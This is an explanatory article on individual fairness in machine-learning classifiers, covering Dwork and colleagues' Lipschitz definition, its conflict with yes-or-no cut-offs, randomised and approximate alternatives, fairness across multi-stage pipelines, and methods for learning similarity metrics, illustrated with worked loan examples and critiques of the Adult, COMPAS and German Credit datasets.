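# Individual Fairness in Classifiers: Whether It Can Be Achieved and Why Mitigation Methods Often Fail to Improve It

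## What does it mean to treat similar people similarly?

Individual fairness requires a classifier to give similar predictions to similar people. It is part of algorithmic fairness, the study of discrimination in automated decisions about loans, jobs, university places or bail. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Most later work took up group fairness instead, which compares a statistic such as the acceptance rate between groups of people. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, attribute this imbalance to the fact that anyone with a classifier's outputs and a record of group membership can compute a group statistic, whereas individual fairness needs a prior judgement about how similar any two people are.

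### From a loan application to a decision

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into categories. A bank's classifier takes the facts on a loan application, such as income, existing debts and years in the present job, and returns either "grant" or "refuse". In machine learning, a program derives this procedure from past loans whose outcomes the bank knows. The classifier usually computes a score, which rises with the applicant's estimated chance of repaying, and then compares it with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.60, an applicant who scores 0.63 gets the loan and one who scores 0.58 does not. This yes-or-no output is called a hard decision.

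A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, for which law or policy restricts discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rules that require creditors to treat applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. But withholding a protected attribute from a classifier does not remove the attribute's influence. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points to redundant encodings, which are other facts that a program can use to work out the attribute. For example, a home address can be a strong clue to race.

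### Two group criteria and a gap in both

Write Ŷ for the bank's decision (1 if it grants the loan), Y for what the applicant would really do (1 for repaying) and A for a protected attribute with two values, 0 and 1. Demographic parity means that both groups have the same chance of a favourable decision:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds makes the same comparison separately among people who would repay and people who would default:

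P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1 the formula equates the true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. For y = 0 it equates the false positive rates, the share of defaulters who get one. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly because demographic parity can forbid a perfect classifier. If one group repays more often than the other, a bank that lent to exactly the people who repay would violate demographic parity but satisfy equalised odds. They also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates.

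Neither formula protects two applicants who resemble each other. Suppose a bank has eight applicants and uses a cut-off of 0.70 for group 0 and 0.50 for group 1:

| Applicant | Group | Income | Debts | Score | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0 | $62,000 | $4,000 | 0.86 | yes | grant |
| Brook | 0 | $55,000 | $6,000 | 0.77 | no | grant |
| Clark | 0 | $43,000 | $8,000 | 0.62 | yes | refuse |
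| Dunn | 0 | $31,000 | $12,000 | 0.41 | no | refuse |
| Evans | 1 | $43,500 | $8,000 | 0.63 | yes | grant |
| Ford | 1 | $38,000 | $9,000 | 0.54 | no | grant |
| Gray | 1 | $30,000 | $11,000 | 0.42 | yes | refuse |
| Hale | 1 | $24,000 | $13,000 | 0.31 | no | refuse |

The bank lends to two of the four applicants in each group, so demographic parity holds. In each group it also lends to one of the two people who would repay and one of the two who would not, so equalised odds holds as well. Yet Clark and Evans differ by $500 in income and 0.01 in score, both would repay, and only Evans gets a loan. With a single cut-off of 0.60, both would get loans, but the bank would then lend to three people in group 0 and only one in group 1.

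This can happen because Hardt and colleagues' criterion is what they call oblivious, meaning that it depends only on the decision, the true outcome and the protected attribute. It does not use incomes or debts, so it does not reflect that Clark and Evans are nearly identical applicants. Hardt and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because auditors often have no access to the features and because interpreting a particular feature requires the kind of subjective judgment they wanted to avoid.

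### Why Dwork and colleagues thought group criteria insufficient

Dwork and colleagues wrote before equalised odds existed, and their criticism concerns demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. They saw some merit in parity, partly because it neutralises redundant encodings. A classifier that accepts both groups at the same rate cannot be using home addresses to keep one group out. But they gave three examples in which parity holds and the outcome is still plainly unfair to individuals.

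An employer can hire equal proportions of two groups and still treat individuals unfairly, without any ill will. Suppose families in a minority culture steer the most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while families in the rest of the population do the reverse. An employer who doesn't know this and ignores group membership when recruiting from finance will hire the right people from the majority and the wrong ones from the minority, even if it hires the same proportion of each group.

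In the next example, a firm deliberately accepts unqualified members of a group it dislikes, to build a case that spending resources on them is pointless. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version from recruitment, where auditors check that a company interviews enough minority candidates, but the company takes little care over which ones it invites. Hardt and colleagues later added that a bank can end up in the same position unintentionally if its records contain too few members of one group for its program to learn to tell good borrowers from bad ones in that group.

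In the last example, an advertiser can exploit the fact that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. It shows an advertisement to members of a protected group who are likely to want the product and to outsiders who almost certainly do not. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but nearly everyone who clicks on it belongs to the protected group, so the advertiser has in effect identified them.

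All of these failures lie in the choice of particular people within a group, about which an acceptance rate carries no information.

### The definition

Dwork and colleagues' alternative gives mathematical form to a maxim that philosophers usually trace to Aristotle, that justice means treating like cases alike. In the notation now common, a classifier M is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

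D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- M(x) is what the classifier assigns to person x. In the original framework this is a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, for example a 70% chance of a loan and a 30% chance of a refusal. A classifier that works this way, and then draws the decision by chance, is a randomised classifier.
- d(x, y) is the similarity metric, which gives the distance between two people for the purpose of one particular decision. It is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and everybody is at distance zero from themselves. Two people may be close together for a mortgage and far apart for a nursing post.
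- D is a distance between two sets of probabilities, and so measures how differently the classifier treats x and y.
- L is a positive constant that fixes how much difference in treatment a given difference between people can justify. The larger it is, the weaker the requirement.

Mathematicians call a bound of this form a Lipschitz condition. The constant is a later addition. Dwork and colleagues wrote D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), so the metric alone sets the scale. They used the letter L for the loss that a decision causes the bank. Benítez-Peña and colleagues and Wang and colleagues write the constant separately.

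Dwork and colleagues considered two choices for D. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes a: D(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|. With only two outcomes, it is the gap between two people's chances of a loan. If L = 1, two applicants are 0.05 apart on the metric, and one has a 70% chance, the other's chance must be between 65% and 75%. Clark and Evans have chances of 0 and 1, so the distance between their treatments is 1, the largest possible value. With L = 1, the bank's decisions would meet the condition only if the metric distance between them were also at least 1.

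The other choice compares probabilities as ratios. For each outcome, it divides the larger probability by the smaller, then takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. If two people are 0.1 apart and L = 1, no outcome may be more than about 10.5% more likely for one than for the other. The two measures diverge when an outcome is rare. If one applicant has a 1% chance of getting a loan and another has a 6% chance, the total variation distance is only 0.05, but the ratio measure treats the difference as large because the second applicant is six times as likely to get the loan. Dwork and colleagues also thought the ratio measure was potentially better because total variation never exceeds 1, so using it requires scaling the metric to run from nearly 0 for similar people to nearly 1 for very dissimilar ones.

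The condition alone does not determine whom the bank should accept. A bank that gave every applicant the same 40% chance of acceptance would satisfy it but lend badly. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among all those that satisfy the condition. With either choice of D, this optimisation problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Lenders can use the same metric and reach different answers. If the metric measures similarity in creditworthiness, one lender may advertise a product to people with poor credit and another to people with good credit, provided each treats people of similar creditworthiness alike.

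Benítez-Peña and colleagues also give a coarser version with two tolerances, ε and ε′, in which any two people within ε of each other must receive predictions within ε′ of each other. This version does not constrain the predictions for pairs further apart than ε, whereas the Lipschitz condition constrains every pair, but more loosely as the distance grows.

This condition depends on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues counted the availability of such a metric among the most challenging parts of their framework. The condition also does not guarantee equal acceptance rates, because two groups may receive very different outcomes if the metric places their members far apart.

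### Three stages of mitigation

Researchers usually group bias mitigation methods, which aim to make classifiers fairer, by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some past loans more weight or by replacing the applicants' features with new ones from which the protected attribute is hard to recover. In-processing changes the training procedure, often by adding a penalty for unfairness to the error that training minimises. Post-processing adjusts only the model's outputs, as the bank did when it used two cut-offs for its eight applicants. Hardt and colleagues achieve equalised odds by post-processing, and their method uses only an applicant's score and group.

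Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an earlier review of 341 studies, of which 123 covered pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. In-processing builds fairness into what the model learns, but it takes more computation and ties the method to one kind of model. Post-processing works on any trained classifier, including one that a bank has bought and cannot retrain.

### The three standard datasets

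Much of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from three datasets. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found that 118 used Adult, 81 used COMPAS and 35 used German Credit. All three datasets have faults that affect what an experiment can establish.

Adult describes 48,842 people who answered a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which Fabris and colleagues think has little social use. The threshold also distorts results. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of individual incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A classifier can therefore be accurate on both groups by predicting that almost no one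 in them earns more than $50,000. A standard statistical model was right for 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone, which reverses the usual pattern of worse performance on disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. Demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so experiments on the standard version can understate how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier fairer. The threshold is also awkward for individual fairness, because a person earning $49,900 and a person earning $50,100 have opposite labels in the training data.

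COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the dataset of the same name for its 2016 investigation into racial bias in the tool. The dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the tool scored in 2013 and 2014, and the usual task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the main file. ProPublica's arrest records stopped at the end of March 2016, so people scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The journalists dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, which left 998 surplus reoffenders in a file of 7,214 people. Barenstein's correction lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changes the false positive and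 false negative rates.

*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, raises a problem that is harder to fix. The dataset records new arrests, which depend on where and whom the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. It also lacks outcomes for people who stayed in jail, since they had no opportunity to be arrested again. The criminal histories that a classifier takes as input also depend on policing. The paper quotes Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who took three past arrests as a sign of serious trouble on a white man's record but thought they meant very little on a Black man's. Two defendants with identical records may therefore be quite different, and any similarity metric computed from those records will miss the difference.

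German Credit is the smallest of the three and comes closest to the running example. It contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether the borrower kept to the contract. It leaves out applicants the bank refused, and its 300 bad loans are a far larger share than the bank really had. *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, lists severe errors in the older documentation. The worst for fairness research is that one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the file, and any comparison of men with women puts some people in the wrong group. The experiments in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) still use sex as the protected attribute for German Credit.

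Ding and colleagues published better replacements for Adult from a much larger census survey, including an income task with about 1.66 million people. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets, paired them with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases, and trained 5,440 models with seven mitigation methods and an untreated baseline. No method was consistently best, the rankings changed between datasets, and many of the changes in score were no larger than 0.01. They measured fairness by demographic parity and equalised odds and did not test individual fairness. Still, if group fairness results transfer this poorly between datasets, a finding about individual fairness that rests only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit needs checking on other datasets before anyone relies on it.

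## Can a classifier that answers yes or no satisfy the definition?

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) states that if a bank's feature space is connected, the only yes-or-no classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition are those that accept every applicant or refuse every applicant. Connected here means that a continuous path joins any two possible applicants.

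### Why any cut-off breaks the condition

Suppose a rule accepts applicant x and refuses applicant y. The decision must change from "grant" to "refuse" somewhere along any path from x to y through the possible applicants in between. Around that point there are two possible applicants, x′ and y′, as close together as one likes, who get opposite answers. Their treatments differ by 1, so the condition requires 1 ≤ L · d(x′, y′), which fails when they are closer than 1/L. Raising L doesn't help, because there is always a closer pair with opposite answers.

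Suppose a bank approves everyone with a credit score of 650 or more, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. Applicants at 649 and 651 are 0.02 apart but receive opposite decisions, so L would have to be at least 50. For applicants at 649.9 and 650.1, L would have to be at least 500. A smoother or more accurate score would not solve the problem, because the jump comes from the cut-off.

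There are two ways around the result, but neither is much use to a bank. If nobody scores between 600 and 700, a cut-off of 650 satisfies the condition with L = 1, because everyone it accepts is at least 1 away from everyone it refuses, but few lenders can count on such a gap. If scores are always whole numbers, any two applicants on opposite sides of the cut-off are at least 0.01 apart, so L = 100 is enough. But with L = 100 the condition also permits every other yes-or-no rule based on those scores, including one that approves odd scores and refuses even ones.

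### Chances instead of answers

Dwork and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the condition for randomised classifiers. Suppose the bank approves nobody below 600 and everybody above 700, and the probability of approval rises in a straight line in between. An applicant at 649 then has a 0.49 chance of a loan, and an applicant at 651 has a 0.51 chance. The difference of 0.02 equals the distance between the two applicants, and the condition holds for every pair with L = 1. A steeper rise requires a larger L. If the probability rises from 0 to 1 over 50 points, L must be 2, and L grows without limit as the range narrows towards a single cut-off.

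Randomising makes the bank's decisions less accurate. It refuses one in ten applicants at 690 and approves one in ten at 610. Applicants can also improve their chances by reapplying. If the bank makes a fresh draw for each application, someone at 610 who applies ten times has a 65% chance of at least one approval. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) lists this weakness among the reasons to avoid randomised classifiers, and adds that treating one person differently on different occasions conflicts with ordinary ideas of fairness.

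Two applicants at exactly 650 have the same chance of a loan, but if the bank draws separately for each of them, they get different answers half the time. Wu and colleagues analyse the simple remedy of drawing one random cut-off and using it for everybody. In the example, the bank picks a number between 600 and 700 and approves everyone at or above it. Each applicant's chance of approval stays the same, but two people at 650 now always get the same answer. People at 649 and 651 get different answers only when the cut-off falls between them, which happens 2% of the time, compared with 50% for separate draws.

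A shared cut-off makes the bank's lending less predictable. With 100 applicants at 650, separate draws produce about 50 loans, while a shared cut-off produces either 100 or none. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that randomly sorts people into clusters, usually keeping similar people together, and gives each cluster its own cut-off. If the original classifier is fair with L = 1, their method is guaranteed to raise L to at most 1.5, apart from a small additive error. In one worked case, at least three in four of the rules that the procedure might draw give the same answer to both people in at least 76% of pairs within 0.05 of each other.

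Drawing the cut-off at random does not overturn the impossibility result. Once the bank has drawn a cut-off, it applies a hard rule, and somebody just below the line gets a different decision from somebody just above it. The treatment is fair only on average over the possible draws. Even then, Wu and colleagues prove that if a bank chooses at random from a finite list of N hard rules, at least one of them not constant, some very close pairs will always differ in expected treatment by about 1/N. This difference is negligible when the list is long.

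### Are equal chances enough?

Whether a fair chance counts as fair treatment is a philosophical question, and the best-developed argument that it does concerns scarce goods. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason why fairness requires that a person receive something. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it outright to either one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the loser a chance at the kidney, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Broome extends the argument to unequal claims, reasoning that if equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to deserve no chance.

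Jain and colleagues turn this into two requirements: a stronger claim must bring a better chance, and even a weak claim must bring some chance. A hard cut-off violates both, since anyone below the line gets no chance, however strong their claim. These requirements overlap with individual fairness but differ from it. Giving everybody the same chance satisfies the Lipschitz condition but ignores the strength of claims. The sloping rule above gives no chance to anyone below 600, which would be unfair under Broome's account if those applicants had any claim to a loan.

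The argument is less convincing for loans than for kidneys, because a bank can often lend to everyone who qualifies. Jain and colleagues' second argument depends less on scarcity. Predictions are uncertain, and a fixed rule makes the same mistakes about the same people every time. In the rebuilt version of the Adult dataset, 95% of people have the same recorded features as someone in the opposite income class, so no rule based on those features could classify them all correctly. The harm grows when many organisations use the same rule. If three banks share a cut-off of 650, all three refuse an applicant at 649. If they use the sloping rule and draw independently, the chance that all three refuse is about 13%.

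Neither argument changes the fact that an applicant sees only the decision, not the probability behind it. If the bank refuses someone with a score of 650 who knows of another person with the same score who got a loan, the refused applicant can't tell from those two cases whether the bank held an honest lottery or discriminated. To find out, an auditor would need either the classifier's probabilities or many of its decisions.

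### Finding the best fair classifier

For yes-or-no decisions, the linear program that Dwork and colleagues use to find the least costly fair classifier has one unknown per applicant, the approval probability p(x):

minimise the average over x of [p(x) · loss(x, grant) + (1 − p(x)) · loss(x, refuse)]

subject to |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, and 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for every applicant

Suppose a bank has only two applicants, with scores of 640 and 660, who are 0.2 apart, so their chances of approval can differ by at most 0.2. The bank expects to lose $100 on a loan to the applicant at 640 and earn $300 on a loan to the one at 660. Without the constraint, it would lend only to the applicant at 660 and earn $300. Under the constraint, it does best by approving that applicant for certain and the one at 640 with probability 0.8, which earns $220 on average. If the expected loss on the applicant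 at 640 were $400 instead, the bank would do best by refusing that applicant and approving the one at 660 with probability 0.2. The bank can therefore meet the constraint by treating the weaker applicant better or the stronger one worse, and it will choose whichever is more profitable.

The difficulty is the number of constraints. With n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of people roughly quadruples the number of constraints. The eight loan applicants in the earlier table make 28 pairs, the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit make 499,500, and the 48,842 people in Adult make about 1.19 billion. The running time of such a program grows only as a power of n, which counts as efficient in theory, but a program the size of Adult's still takes a lot of computation. For very large populations, Dwork and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation, borrowed from differential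 privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. It replaces each person with a randomly chosen one, with nearby people much more likely to be chosen than distant ones. They can bound the resulting loss when the metric has a simple enough geometry, but they also show that in some settings the loss of any fair method must grow with the number of dimensions.

### From the training sample to new people

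The linear program sets probabilities only for the people it includes. Dwork and colleagues note that a bank with only a sample of the population would still have to extend the classifier to everybody else. A bank would normally do this by learning a formula that turns features into probabilities, but a formula that satisfies the condition for every pair in the sample can violate it for other pairs. If a small group has no members in the training data, a classifier can discriminate against it and still appear perfectly fair.

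Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, respond by allowing a few violations. They call a classifier h, which gives each person a probability of approval, (α, γ)-approximately fair if

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population. The number γ is a small allowance on each comparison, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed it. Setting both to zero brings back the original condition, apart from pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

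Rothblum and Yona prove that a classifier that is (α, γ)-fair on a large enough sample is very likely to be almost as fair, in this weaker sense, on the whole population. The sample size depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is and on how large a gap in fairness between the sample and the population the bank will accept. Halving the acceptable gap in α requires about four times as many people. Their proof pairs up the people in the sample so that each person appears in only one pair, because comparisons that share a person are not statistically independent.

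Computing time improves as well. Finding the most accurate classifier under a limit on the number of violating pairs is a hard optimisation problem, so Rothblum and Yona limit the total size of the violations instead. For linear formulas, a computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows only as a power of the sample size and the required precision. They extend the method to logistic formulas, whose probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, but the running time then grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve, and a very steep curve is nearly a cut-off. In both cases they guarantee a result at least about as accurate as the best perfectly fair classifier of the same kind.

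Rothblum and Yona also show that a fast algorithm may be unable to find an accurate, perfectly fair classifier even when a simple one exists. They construct one metric that places everybody at distance 1 from everybody else, so it imposes no restriction. Under another, each person has a hidden twin at distance zero whose correct label is the opposite. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no fast algorithm can tell these metrics apart. A fast learner that must never be unfair therefore has to allow for hidden twins, and does little better than guessing even when there are none. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that the metrics are contrived. Their result rules out a fast method that works for every metric, but there could still be one that works for the metrics people actually use.

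The relaxation no longer protects particular individuals. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 applicants, a bank could treat 50 of them unfairly compared with everybody else and still pass, because those 50 appear in just under 1% of randomly drawn pairs. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that single people and small groups may suffer discrimination. They can promise that, with α = 0.01, at most 10% of people have fairness violations with more than 10% of the population.

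The relaxed definition also allows yes-or-no classifiers. If credit scores are spread evenly from 300 to 850, the 650 cut-off violates the condition only for pairs on opposite sides of the line and less than 100 points apart. These are about 3.3% of all pairs, so the classifier would pass if a regulator set α at 0.04. But the violations all involve people within 100 points of the cut-off. An applicant at 649 is in violation with about 18% of the population, while an applicant at 500 is in violation with nobody. A classifier can therefore have a low overall violation rate and still treat applicants at 649 and 651 differently, which is the problem the definition was meant to address.

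### Fair parts, unfair whole

Real decisions often come in stages. A firm might screen applications, interview some candidates, hire a few and later promote one. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a later step uses only the outcome of a fair earlier step, the combination is fair too. But the combination can be unfair if the later step compares people with the others who passed the earlier one.

*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that has struggled to keep minority employees. It places talented minority recruits on the same team so they can support each other, and spreads talented majority recruits across the other teams. Each team later promotes its best performer.

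Some illustrative numbers show how this goes wrong. Let qualifications run from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two candidates be the difference in their qualifications. The company forms five possible teams of four and hires one of them by lot, so every candidate has a 20% chance of a job. One team consists of four minority candidates, all rated 0.9. Each of the others has one majority candidate rated 0.9 and three people rated 0.3. The manager of the hired team then promotes one member, favouring the strongest as far as the Lipschitz condition with L = 1 allows within the team:

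| | Chance of being hired | Chance of promotion once hired | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority candidate rated 0.9 | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Majority candidate rated 0.9 | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Both stages satisfy the condition. Hiring treats everybody alike, and within a mixed team the strongest member's chance of promotion exceeds the others' by 0.6, which equals the distance between them. Yet equally qualified candidates, who are at distance zero, have very different chances of promotion. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find nothing wrong. Putting each talented minority recruit in a team of weaker colleagues would improve their chances of promotion. But it would lower their pay if the company paid every team member the same bonus, based on the team's average performance.

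Checking only people's overall chances can also miss differences in how they are treated. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan describe two equally qualified candidates who are equally likely to get a job offer. Any offer to the first carries a 70% chance of promotion. An offer to the second comes with guaranteed promotion 70% of the time and no prospect of promotion 30% of the time. They are equally likely to be promoted overall, but only the second knows when the offer arrives whether promotion will follow.

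One proposed remedy is to design the first stage with the later ones in mind. The company should give similar candidates similar chances of ending up with each kind of team, as well as similar chances of being hired. The designers of the hiring stage need to know what kinds of promotion and pay rules might follow, but not the exact rule. Selection methods that meet this requirement provably exist for several realistic families of rules. This makes individual fairness a property of the whole process, which is a problem when different departments or firms run different stages.

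### Applicants who adapt to the cut-off

If the bank announces its cut-off, some applicants will raise their scores to reach it, perhaps by paying off a credit card. Researchers call this strategic classification. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cut-off that still refuses somebody violates individual fairness here too, as long as applicants' scores differ enough. The violation occurs in both the decisions and the costs applicants bear.

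In their model, larger score increases take more effort, and applicants make the effort only if a loan is worth more to them than the effort required. Suppose that nobody finds an increase of more than 20 points worthwhile. With a cut-off of 650, everyone from 630 upwards gets a loan. An applicant at 631 works to gain 19 points and is approved, while an applicant at 629 makes no effort and is refused. The jump in decisions has moved from 650 to 630, and effort now jumps at the same place, from none to nearly the most that anyone would make.

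A random cut-off removes both jumps if it is not too likely to fall within any narrow range of scores. Zuo and Khalili divide the possible cut-offs into bins and use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution that meets this condition. They tested the method on two datasets. To measure unfairness, they divided the difference in expected decisions for each pair of people by the distance between them, and took the largest result. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed positives and false positives.

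| Data | Rule | Largest ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores (5,000 simulated applicants) | best fixed cut-off | 4.42 | 0.986 |
| | random cut-off, strictest limit | 0.10 | 0.975 |
| Law students (18,692 records, predicting who passes the bar exam) | best fixed cut-off | 3.16 | 0.680 |
| | random cut-off, loosest limit | 0.56 | 0.587 |
| | random cut-off, strictest limit | 0.18 | 0.545 |

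Enforcing fairness barely lowered performance on the credit data, but on the law school data even the loosest limit lowered the F1 score by 0.09. The ratios for fixed cut-offs are finite only because a finite dataset has a smallest distance between points on opposite sides of the cut-off. In the credit experiment the distance also includes race, so two applicants with the same score but different races count as dissimilar.

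The model makes some strong assumptions. It requires a single score that ranks everyone by their chance of repaying, and it assumes that the effort needed to improve depends only on the number of points gained. It also calculates each applicant's effort as if the applicant knew which cut-off the bank had drawn. Applicants would behave differently if the bank kept the draw secret until after they applied, because they would have to decide how much effort a better chance was worth.

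## Who decides which people are similar?

Dwork and colleagues expected regulators or civil rights organisations to supply the similarity metric. Nearly a decade later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues knew of no widely accepted metric for most machine learning tasks (*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, 2020). A bank that wants to be individually fair therefore has to find one itself. It can ask experts, infer a metric from examples or a causal model, or do without a stated metric and let an auditor object to particular decisions. All of these methods rely on someone's judgement about which differences between people should count.

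### Why ordinary distance is not enough

The easiest metric to compute is Euclidean distance, which treats an applicant's features as coordinates and measures the straight line between two applicants. Suppose three people apply for a loan:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Postcode area | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivers | $40,000 | 2 | North | woman |
| Jones | $41,000 | 7 | North | man |
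| Klein | $46,000 | 3 | South | woman |

Whether Ivers is closer to Jones or to Klein depends on choices that look purely technical:

| Features and units | Ivers to Jones | Ivers to Klein | Nearest to Ivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in dollars, time in job in years | 1,000 | 6,000 | Jones |
| Income in units of $10,000, time in job in units of five years | 1.00 | 0.63 | Klein |
| The same, plus a difference of 1 for another postcode area | 1.00 | 1.18 | Jones |
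| The same, plus a difference of 1 for the other sex | 1.42 | 1.18 | Klein |

If income is measured in dollars and job tenure in years, a difference of one dollar counts as much as a difference of one year, so income almost entirely determines which people count as similar. Data scientists often avoid this by dividing each feature by its spread in the data. This removes the effect of units but gives a typical difference in income the same weight as a typical difference in job tenure, and nobody has argued that the two should matter equally. The distance between two people also changes when a different set of people applies, because the spread depends on who is in the data.

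These choices affect how much protection people get. With L = 1 and the distance in the second row of the table, Ivers's and Klein's chances of a loan can differ by at most 0.63. Once the metric includes postcode, the distance between them exceeds 1, and the Lipschitz condition no longer limits how differently the bank can treat them. If postcode strongly predicts race, the metric makes people of different races dissimilar even though it doesn't include race. Including sex directly increases the distance between men and women.

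Leaving the protected attribute out of the similarity metric can also be wrong. In Dwork and colleagues' example of recruiting from engineering and finance, a metric that ignores culture treats the wrong people as similar.

Most methods for learning a metric look for a weighted version of Euclidean distance called a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y) = √[(x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)]

Here x − y lists the differences between two people, feature by feature, and K is a square table of weights. The diagonal entries set how much each feature counts, and the others set how much pairs of features count in combination. With 20 features, K contains 210 distinct numbers. Few people could choose these directly, so the methods infer them from simpler judgements.

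### Asking an expert

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes questioning a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and can recognise similar cases without having to explain why. A triplet question asks whether Ivers is more like Jones or more like Klein. A numerical question asks how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento expects people to find numerical questions much harder to answer consistently, so the procedure asks as few of them as possible:

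1. Choose one applicant as a reference point, called a representative.
2. Use triplet questions to sort everybody else by distance from the representative.
3. Ask for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the sorted list. If they differ by more than a chosen tolerance, split the list in half and repeat for each half. Otherwise, give everybody in that part of the list the same distance.
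4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from the representative.

If two applicants are 0.3 and 0.5 from the representative, the estimated distance between them is 0.2. Their true distance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, because they may differ from the representative in different ways. Ilvento notes that an underestimate is safe, because a classifier that treats two people similarly enough for a distance of 0.2 also does so for any larger distance. But if the estimates are far too low, a bank has to treat quite different applicants almost alike, which makes its decisions less accurate. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

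For the 1,000 borrowers in German Credit, sorting takes roughly 10,000 triplet questions per representative, or about 28 hours of work at ten seconds a question. The number of numerical questions grows much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of people, whereas asking directly about every pair would take 499,500 of them.

The procedure makes no assumption about the form of the metric, but it does assume that the arbiters all agree, never change their minds and never contradict themselves. A relaxed version allows an arbiter to call a comparison too close to decide and to give slightly wrong numbers, but the estimated distances can then be wrong by up to four times the arbiter's margin of error. Extending the metric to new applicants also assumes that a program can learn from people's features whether they fall within a given distance of a representative.

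The estimates can also reverse a comparison that every arbiter agreed on. This doesn't violate individual fairness, which never requires a classifier to treat different people differently. But it might still matter, and Ilvento gives the example of a tax system that charges the richest and poorest people one rate and the middle class another.

### Allowing for mistakes

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet questions and allow experts to answer some of them wrongly. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. When an expert considers whether person i is more like j or more like k, the chance of the answer "j" is

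exp(d²(i, k)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

The expert makes mistakes most often when j and k are almost equally distant. If the squared distances are 1 to j and 2 to k, the expert correctly chooses j 73% of the time. If they are 1 and 4, the expert does so 95% of the time.

The method searches for the Mahalanobis weights that make the observed answers most likely. An ordinary search could get stuck on a poor solution, so the algorithm starts from a rough estimate of all the distances. Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the weights is then at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n, where T is the number of search steps and n is the number of people. They also assume that a few underlying qualities account for all the relevant differences between people. Ilvento argues that someone comparing college applicants can't hold two whole files in mind and probably compares them on a few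 broad qualities such as talent and work ethic, which makes the assumption more plausible.

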